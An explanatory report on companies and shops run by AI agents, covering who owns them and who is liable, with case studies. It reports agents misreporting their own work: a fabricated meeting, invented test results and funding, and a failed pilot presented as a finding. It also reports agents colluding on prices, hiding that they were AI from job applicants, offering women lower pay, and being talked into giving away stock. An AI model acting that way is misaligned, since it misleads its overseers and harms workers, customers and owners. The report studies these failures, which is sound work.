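# Companies and markets run by AI agents: who owns them and who answers for them

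## Who manages, owns and answers for a company

An AI agent is software that takes actions toward a goal, such as ordering stock, paying a bill or signing a contract, without a human approving each step. An AI-run company is one whose day-to-day decisions are made by an AI agent, whoever owns it. A few small businesses already work this way. For example, Claude, a model from the American developer Anthropic, has managed a shop named Andon Market. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a legislative subcommittee in Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American corporations, has cleared a draft bill for an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent could manage.

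Whether companies run by AI agents can work depends partly on the software and partly on who owns the business, who gets the money, and whom a customer can sue when something goes wrong. Lawyers and economists developed most of the vocabulary for these questions about people long before AI.

### Four roles in one small company

A business involves four roles. The manager decides what the business does. The owner can sell it, close it or replace the manager. The residual claimant, as economists call this person, receives what is left once the business has paid everyone else. Somebody also answers for harm, by paying damages or going to prison. One founder often fills all four roles, so they are easy to mistake for one.

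Suppose Ines sells herbal tea by post from her kitchen. At first she has no company. She picks the blends, owns the stock and keeps what is left after paying suppliers and taxes. If a label leaves out an ingredient and a customer with an allergy ends up in hospital, the customer sues Ines, and she may lose her house.

As the business grows, Ines registers a company and sells 70% of the shares to investors who have never blended tea. She hires a manager, Tom, on a fixed salary, so the person making the decisions now has no share in the profit. She puts her remaining shares in a trust for her nephew. The trustee holds and votes the shares, and the nephew gets the dividends. If another label is wrong, the customer can sue the company, and also Tom if his own carelessness caused the mistake. The investors can lose only what they paid for their shares. Thousands of firms divide management, ownership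 and liability in similar ways.

Then Tom resigns and an AI agent takes over decisions about suppliers, prices and labels. Deciding is the only one of the four roles it can fill today. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law does not yet recognize any AI system as a person. The agent therefore cannot own shares or have a claim on the profits. It may hold the password to the company's bank account, but it does not own the money there. It also cannot answer for a bad label, because it has no assets to pay damages with and cannot be jailed, so the injured customer has one fewer person to sue than when Tom made the decisions.

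Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware's corporation statute requires directors to be natural persons, meaning humans. An ordinary Delaware corporation run by an agent therefore has a human board above the agent, though the board may do little more than let the agent make the decisions.

### Why firms exist, and why owners watch managers

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) explains why managers direct some production that prices could steer. A workman may move to another department because he was told to, for example, and not because wages had risen there. Coase's explanation was that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the relevant prices and then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees, for pay, to follow directions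 within certain limits. A firm grows when it takes in transactions that the market could have handled and shrinks when it gives them up. Coase's explanation does not depend on who receives the profit, and he observed that an entrepreneur may work for a fixed sum while the employees are paid largely in profit shares. AI agents could shrink firms by lowering the cost of using markets, for instance by comparing hundreds of suppliers in minutes, or enlarge them by lowering the cost of direction, for instance by supervising a warehouse. Coase's theory does not establish which effect is larger.

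Handing decisions to somebody else creates costs. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, would never watch it with the "anxious vigilance" that partners give their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes a principal who engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide, though the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (guarantees of good conduct, or of compensation for bad), and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. At the tea company, the investors pay for an audit, Tom might post a deposit, and some of Tom's choices still suit Tom. An AI manager doesn't seek perks such as a company car, but it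 pursues a task as it understands it, which may not be what the owner meant. Arbel and colleagues argue that its goals never quite match those of its makers or users. It also owns nothing it could pledge, so bonding is possible only if a human or a company puts up the money. Otherwise the owner has to rely on monitoring, and Arbel and colleagues warn that the cost of checking every decision would far outweigh the value of having an agent.

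### The company as a legal person

A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Humans and corporations are both legal persons. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, enterprises had grown so sprawling that no one could say who was responsible, and the law responded by creating the corporation, which has a registered name with identifiable assets behind it. In *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), Britain's House of Lords settled for English law that a registered company is a separate person from its members.

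A company is legally separate from the people behind it but still depends on them. It acts through its board, and Blycha and colleagues stress that its officers can be personally liable for what they do on its behalf. Jensen and Meckling went further and called the firm a legal fiction that links contracts among individuals and has no motives apart from theirs. That description fits somewhat less well when an AI agent negotiates and signs the company's contracts, though humans still own the company and take the profit.

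Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose what they put in but do not owe the company's debts. It protects only the owners. The company still owes the full amount, with all its assets available to pay it, and an owner who personally injures somebody is still liable for that injury. The practical argument for the rule is that few people would buy shares in a business they cannot supervise if a single accident could take their savings. The objection is that owners can keep the gains from a risk while strangers bear part of the losses. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) counts this moral hazard among the existing problems in company law.

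If owners seriously abuse the company form, a court can make them pay the company's debts, which is called veil piercing. If Ines paid her household bills from the company's account and emptied it when the allergy claim arrived, a judge might order her to pay the customer herself. Judges are reluctant to do this, and they normally require more than the company having run out of money. Veil piercing also doesn't help much when nobody can find out who the owner is.

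### How the law treats an AI agent

In law, an agent is a person who can create legal relations between someone else, the principal, and third parties. An agent's acts bind the principal if the agent had actual authority, or if the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the agent had it (ostensible authority). An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. It is not a person and cannot consent to the arrangement, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out in discussing Indian law.

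According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a court would probably still treat the system as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer to its acts. The deployer configured the system, gave it credentials and presented it to the public, and courts have based agency on that kind of conduct before. Suppose the owners of the tea company tell its AI agent to spend at most $5,000, and it orders $50,000 of chamomile from a supplier who didn't know about the cap. The supplier has a good argument that the company must pay. Singapore's courts reasoned similarly in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades by an algorithm. As Blycha and colleagues read the case, the algorithm's conduct bound the company that deployed it, whether or not any human had foreseen the particular trades.

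The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but another page of the website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew, applied and was refused the reduction. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02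 with interest and fees.

People cite *Moffatt* for more than it establishes. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the airline never explained why it thought itself exempt, so nobody has yet fully tested that argument. The chatbot also only talked and did not buy or sign anything. Moffatt won partly because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. A company that tests and supervises its AI agent properly might still defeat a negligence claim over an action nobody could have foreseen.

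California has closed part of that gap. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, and cases involving AI agents will mostly be disputes about foreseeability. Blycha and colleagues argue that deployers should usually lose those disputes, because enough incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published that any deployer ought to know the risk, even if no one could have predicted the exact act.

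Liability is harder to settle when a wrong depends on someone's state of mind. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up founder who has three AI agents handle the market research, the prototype and the pitch to investors without supervising them. If the revenue forecasts in the pitch are false, it is unclear whether there was a fraudulent misrepresentation, because the founder may never have read them. If a human employee had invented the figures, the investors could have sued that employee as well as the company.

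Markovic reports that at least four US states prohibit making an AI system a legal person that could be sued in its own right. Chesterman points out a practical problem with AI personhood. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay the damages, and the car might own nothing.

### When a company has too little to lose

An ordinary company can also have too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because $30,000 is all anyone can collect. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

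The same reasoning covers a company that is considering whether to break a rule. Let G be the gain from breaking it, p the probability that a court makes the company pay, L the liability and A the company's assets. A company that cares only about money goes ahead when

G > p × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Take a gain of $1 million, a probability of 0.2, a liability of $20 million and assets of $0.5 million. If the company could pay in full, the expected cost would be 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million, four times the gain, and it would obey the rule. With its actual assets the expected cost is 0.2 × $0.5 million = $0.1 million, and breaking the rule pays handsomely.

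Tougher penalties would not deter the company, because it can lose only $0.5 million. If L rose to $200 million, the expected cost would still be $0.1 million. Better enforcement would not be enough either, since even if the company were certain to pay, it would lose $0.5 million against a gain of $1 million. It needs to have more at stake. At p = 0.2, it would need at least $5 million in reachable assets for the expected cost to match the gain.

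All this assumes that the owners withdraw the $1 million gain before the court can reach it. If they left it in the company, it would count as assets too, and the expected cost would rise to $0.3 million, which is still too low. The formula also leaves out the future profits an established firm would lose in bankruptcy, so it fits a throwaway company better than a well-known brand. AI-run companies could easily be throwaway companies, because a business that runs on rented computing, with no premises or staff, needs very little capital.

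The threat of prison can deter managers even when their company has no money to pay financial penalties. Courts hold corporations liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a long-running debate over whether financial penalties alone can deter a corporation, which cannot be jailed. If an AI replaces a human manager, the threat of prison can deter only the people around it, and only if prosecutors can tie the offence to any of them.

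Shavell (2005) examined two standard remedies, requiring a minimum of assets and making liability insurance compulsory. Voluntary insurance is not enough, because the parties who most need cover have the least reason to buy it. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would go towards losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Compulsory cover makes the company pay for the whole risk in advance. In the worked example, a fair premium would be $4 million and the scheme would no longer be worthwhile, but most insurers will not cover deliberate rule-breaking at all. For accidents, Shavell's earlier article found that insurance can make injurers less careful when the insurer cannot observe how much care they take, so an insurer of AI-run companies would need to tell careful agents from reckless ones before setting the premium.

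## Shops managed by Claude: Project Vend and Andon Market

Since 2025 Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up run by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, has put AI agents in charge of several small shops. The first was a fridge in an office, and the later ones have leases, staff and walk-in customers. All of the shops take real money, so they test fairly directly whether an agent can do a manager's job.

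### The fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was legally only the manager, but it was told in its instructions that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

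Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees writing to it on Slack. It could search the web and change prices at the checkout. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. For physical work it emailed Andon Labs, which charged by the hour. Claudius believed it was also emailing wholesalers, but its email tool could reach only Andon Labs, which was playing the wholesaler.

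Claudius did some of the work well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. It also adopted a suggestion to sell specialty items by pre-order and refused requests for harmful substances.

Claudius was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

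The largest single loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, colleagues wanted them too, and Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into offering discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away goods, including a cube. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it offered them again.

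On March 31 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which the security team explained that someone had made it believe it was human as a joke. Such false entries matter because lenders, auditors and courts rely on a firm's records. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

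Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, though it thought better tools and instructions could fix most of the failures. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* that its own agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves" and that none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent had offered customers credits that amounted to a loan on terrible terms for the shop.

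### A second phase, with an AI chief executive

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), lists the new tools: software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and payment links that let Claudius collect money before ordering. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so a human checked every purchase.

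Claudius also worked with two other agents. One, named Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. The other, Seymour Cash, became chief executive and set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000. It gave the shortfall as $12,287.25, but by its own figures the shortfall was $12,350.80.

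Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop added machines in New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making Claudius follow procedures. Claudius now had to research a product before quoting a price and delivery date, so it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but these were more realistic.

The chief executive, Cash, probably helped much less. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. On some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic notes that Cash shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. This is a problem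 for any plan to save on monitoring by having one AI agent supervise another.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the agent. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions gradually, without clearly separating the phases. The employees who shopped there had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

Some of them tested it in other ways. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling the difference once they knew the January price. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is well below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to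 employ people. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, an employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected to the job. The humans running the project had to step in and give the post to Cash, as they had planned.

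Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which led the agents to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. This is an unusual agency cost because Claudius favoured the customers at the owner's expense, whereas the usual worry is that managers will favour themselves.

### Journalists as customers

Late in 2025 Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test both the original and improved set-ups in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The giveaways included snacks and a PlayStation 5.

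The reporters were trying to break the system, so their test does not measure how it would perform with ordinary shoppers. But a shop open to the public can also attract people who want to exploit it, and they will tell others about any trick that works.

Newer agents seem harder to fool. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test by about 25 journalists at the business magazine Fortune of Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One journalist forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as official. Vendo rejected it, and also turned down requests for firearms and marijuana. It coped less well when dozens of ordinary requests arrived at once. It lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and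 the goods arrived just in time.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs also tests models in simulation, which costs less than running a real shop and lets it give every model the same task. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the day, the season, the weather and the price. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch the goods, deliveries may arrive late or not at all, and customers may demand refunds. One run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, far more than fit in the agent's context at once, so it has to rely on notes and reminders.

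The score is the money the agent has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark as a test of reliability over a long period rather than reasoning on a single problem. An agent that negotiates well early in the year will still score badly if it later forgets its supplier.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $206 a day for 302 days and finish the year with roughly $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in results from August 2026, at $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the estimate, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Opus 5 was competing with two other models for the same customers, and the three tried to coordinate their prices. Newer models do not always do better. Distill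 Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed on the benchmark.

The simulation leaves out much of what went wrong in the real shops. Its customers can ask for refunds but don't forge letters or rig votes. The agent has no employees to schedule and no landlord or health inspector. The score counts only dollars, so a model that earned money through an illegal agreement would rank above one that refused. Petersson told Fortune that agents do best in the simplest operations, and that cafés and stores are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

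### Andon Market opens

Andon Market opened in April 2026 at 2102 Union Street, in San Francisco's prosperous Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude, but reports differ on the version. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) names Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Opus 4.8. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and works by email and phone.

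Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and picked the stock. The New York Times, quoted in *when an ai agent opens a new store*, found empty front windows, two boxes of a knockoff Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. The bookshelf also held Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI.

Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. One successful applicant, Felix Johnson, had been wary because of AI scams, according to Moneywise. Luna offered the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man, SUCCESS reports.

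Within two weeks, Luna had made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It still predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the opening, Luna cited growing revenue, consignment deals with suppliers and a new book club, but conceded that curiosity about an AI shopkeeper would not keep the shop going through a three-year lease.

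### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, which to the company's knowledge no AI boss had done before. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's employee handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness, but Luna had lost track of the handbook. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) counts 27 late arrivals among the staff, each of which Luna answered with "no worries". Stan's account is kinder to Luna and mentions progressive warnings and extra training, though no contractual action.

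Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was really the right fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports. A staff member told it that the worker had already received warnings, and after more prompting it agreed to dismissal. Luna suggested that a person break the news in a conversation. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

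Luna made the recommendation, but humans raised the issue, supplied a fact that changed the answer and took the final step. Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" is also leading. Andon Labs later replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. This suggests that the decision was not specific to one model, but it is little evidence of whether an agent would have raised the matter unprompted. Petersson said that a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier.

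### Five months of losses

By mid-August, Luna had $61,186 left of its $100,000. In September, a reporter from the local news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, put the balance at about $60,000 and found that revenue was far below the cost of the AI. Providers charge for models by the token, a short piece of text, so an agent that reads camera images and emails all day costs money even when the shop sells nothing.

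The true loss may be larger than the balance suggests. Werchota, a podcaster, puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, compared with $2 a day in the simulation. Five months of rent comes to $37,500, and the balance fell by only $1,314 more than that, $38,814, over roughly the same period. Either sales covered nearly all of the wages, stock and computing, which is hard to reconcile with SFGate's reporting, or Andon Labs pays some of the bills from another account.

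SFGate's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. To buy a can of Olipop, a soda, the reporter had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna, which replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. A clerk stood at the counter but was not allowed to make the sale. The clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost like running the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking staff to pick it up. But it was flexible when staff needed time off, and the clerk called it a decent manager. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), another employee called Luna "a damn near non-entity" and worried more about its failure to make money than about the dismissal.

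### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini instead of Claude. Mona handled paperwork well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how, when Andon Labs sent it the lease, Mona drew up a list of priorities that included registering the food business and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and hired two baristas. It also made good sales to the few people who approached it with a proposal. One customer paid $952 for 300 vouchers for free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

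Its purchasing was much worse. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) also records that Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves as well. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order and sandwiches came off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that Mona forgot earlier orders once they had dropped out of its context window.

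Mona also warned a barista to expect an event for 150 people that nobody had planned, according to InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026).

By May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the spending to unnecessary supplies, while Andon Labs blamed set-up costs. If the $13,000 deposit came out of the budget, Andon Labs' explanation is better, because gloves and napkins could be only a small part of the spending.

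The café was still losing money six months later, in November, and set-up costs can't explain that. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the takings. The vouchers priced a coffee at about $3.17, so ten coffees would bring in around $32. A human manager would cost far more than that per day. Mona may therefore be cheaper than a human manager, but the café has too few customers to support either, and attracting customers is part of a manager's job.

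### Who fills the four roles at Andon Market

Luna makes most of the everyday decisions at Andon Market, and the other three roles belong to Andon Labs.

Pirate Wires identifies Andon Labs as the owner of Andon Market, although the shop's website calls it San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner". Luna cannot own a shop because it is not a legal person. The founders of Andon Labs supplied the capital and set the goal, as owners would, and they could close the shop or replace Luna with another model.

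The takings belong to Andon Labs as well, though Luna collects them through the payment services Stripe and Square. As the residual claimant, Andon Labs would keep any profit the shop made, and so far it has absorbed the losses.

The lease is probably the largest obligation. At $7,500 a month, three years of rent comes to $270,000, nearly three times the budget Luna received. Petersson told USA Today that "we did have to sign the lease", and Blooloop's *Andon Market* names Andon Labs as the signatory. If the founders signed only on the company's behalf, the landlord can claim unpaid rent only from the company, but a personal guarantee, which landlords often require of young companies, would put the founders' own savings at risk.

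Andon Labs formally employs the staff, who have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. In its launch post, the company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "for now". A dismissed worker with a legal claim would bring it against Andon Labs. A woman whom Luna had offered $2 an hour less than a man for the same work would also bring any claim against the company, since equal-pay laws bind the employer regardless of who or what set the wage.

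A customer hurt by something the shop sold would also sue Andon Labs, and perhaps the product's maker. Under California's Civil Code, Andon Labs could not defend itself by arguing that Luna had acted autonomously. A supplier with an unpaid invoice would similarly look to Andon Labs for payment, because Andon Labs gave Luna the card and publicly presented it as the shop's manager.

An academic at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. At Andon Market the answer is fairly clear, because a known company runs the agent. It is less certain how much an injured customer could collect. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* lists a team of eight, so damages for a serious injury could exceed what the company can pay, unless it is well insured.

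### "No human decision-makers"

At a Fortune conference in June 2026, Petersson said that Andon Labs' agents were running real businesses with no human decision-makers. There is some truth to this. Luna chose the candles and interviewed the clerks, Mona dealt with Swedish permits, and the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. No human approves each price or email, so these agents have more independence than Claudius had when a person checked every purchase.

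But it is wrong as a description of Andon Market. Andon Labs' operations team approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Its staff prompted the dismissal, reviewed it and carried it out. Andon Labs also runs the computer systems Luna depends on, as Luna told Sherwood News. The clerks, too, make some decisions that Luna treats as its own. When Luna tells one of them to check something in the back, the clerk sometimes ignores the instruction so as not to leave the sales floor unattended.

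These interventions are few compared with the hundreds of small choices Luna makes, but they include the decisions with the greatest legal or financial consequences. A branch manager in a retail chain works under similar limits. Head office signs the lease, sets a spending limit and reviews dismissals, but the manager still makes other decisions.

Petersson also has a product to sell. Andon Labs advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" on its Y Combinator page, where it calls the safety that human oversight provides a mirage. In September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent it says can run any company fully autonomously. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, is too harsh in seeing no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up, because Andon Labs has published many of its agents' failures, including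 the prompting behind the dismissal. But the publicity and data can make the shop useful to Andon Labs even without a profit, so the company has had less reason to replace the manager than an ordinary owner would.

Petersson told the same audience that AI could already run a vending-machine company, and was perhaps two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care. The first claim has the most evidence, because the machine in Anthropic's office became profitable, with humans filling the shelves and paying the suppliers. Andon Market and the café are much smaller than Walmart and still lose money. A business that used Pion would, like Andon Labs now, sign the lease, employ the staff and be the defendant if the agent harmed someone.

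## Office companies staffed by AI agents

An office firm should suit AI agents better than a café does, because nearly everything a software company or consultancy sells is a file or a message. An agent can produce those without anyone to stock shelves or make sandwiches. But bad office work is harder to spot. A barista can see right away that 3,000 rubber gloves are too many, while a client may need months to learn that a market forecast was wrong.

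### HurumoAI

In 2025 the American journalist Evan Ratliff founded the start-up HurumoAI. He told Scientific American that all the other co-founders and employees were AI agents. Futurism calls HurumoAI the ultimate test of the "one-person billion-dollar company" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted.

Ratliff described the set-up in the magazine Wired. The agents ran on Lindy, a commercial platform for AI assistants, and each had a name and a job. Kyle Law was chief executive, Ash Roy was chief technology officer and Megan Flores handled marketing. They could send emails, post on Slack and talk on the phone in synthetic voices. Each agent's memory was a document to which the system added a summary of whatever the agent had just done.

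The agents did nothing until something triggered them, such as a message, and then they often failed to stop. When some of them claimed on Slack to have spent the weekend hiking, Ratliff joked that this sounded like a company offsite, and the agents began planning one. They exchanged more than 150 messages while he was busy elsewhere and stopped only when they had used up the $30 of credit on the account.

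The agents also invented work. Roy phoned Ratliff to report that user testing had finished on Friday and that the app's performance on mobile phones was up 40%. Nobody had tested anything, and Roy had no development team. Law falsely claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure sum from friends and family. These inventions went into the memory documents, so the agents later treated them as facts and built on them. Claudius's notes in Anthropic's office similarly recorded a meeting that never took place. Ratliff's interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking covers how easily an outsider might exploit this weakness and rewrite an agent's memory by pretending to know the agent.

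Within a few months, HurumoAI had a working version of Sloth Surf, a website for procrastinators. The user chooses a way to waste time, and an agent browses the internet in the user's place and sends back a summary.

*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes the company much as its title does, which is true of the messages but less true of the management. Ratliff set up the company, invented the staff, gave them their tasks, paid the bills and worked out which progress reports were false. Maty Bohacek, a computer science student at Stanford, helped by writing software to run the agents' meetings. It let Ratliff choose who attended and limit how often each agent could speak, and the meetings became much more useful.

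Law and Flores were co-founders in name only. An investor misled by Law's made-up seven-figure sum could have sued only Ratliff and the company.

### Tests on office tasks

HurumoAI was only one company, and Ratliff ran it partly to tell a good story, but researchers have measured the same abilities more systematically. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu et al., 2024) tests agents in a simulated software firm with a code repository, file storage, project tracker and chat server. Its 175 tasks are the kind the firm's employees would do in software development, project management, data science, human resources, finance and administration. Some tasks require the agent to get information from colleagues, who are played by language models.

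Xu and colleagues divided each task into checkpoints worth points, and gave partial credit as follows:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × C

where C is 1 if the agent completed the whole task and 0 if it did not. An agent that earned four points out of five would score 0.4, so almost finishing is worth less than half as much as finishing.

The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks and scored 34.4% with partial credit. In a later version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 30%. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier. One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the chat server, so it gave another user that colleague's name. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

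More recently, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested leading models on the regular work of employees at the research organization Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they expect of staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average their work met 65% of the requirements, and every task would have been sent back for revision if a human had submitted it.

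One of the mistakes resembled those made at HurumoAI. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

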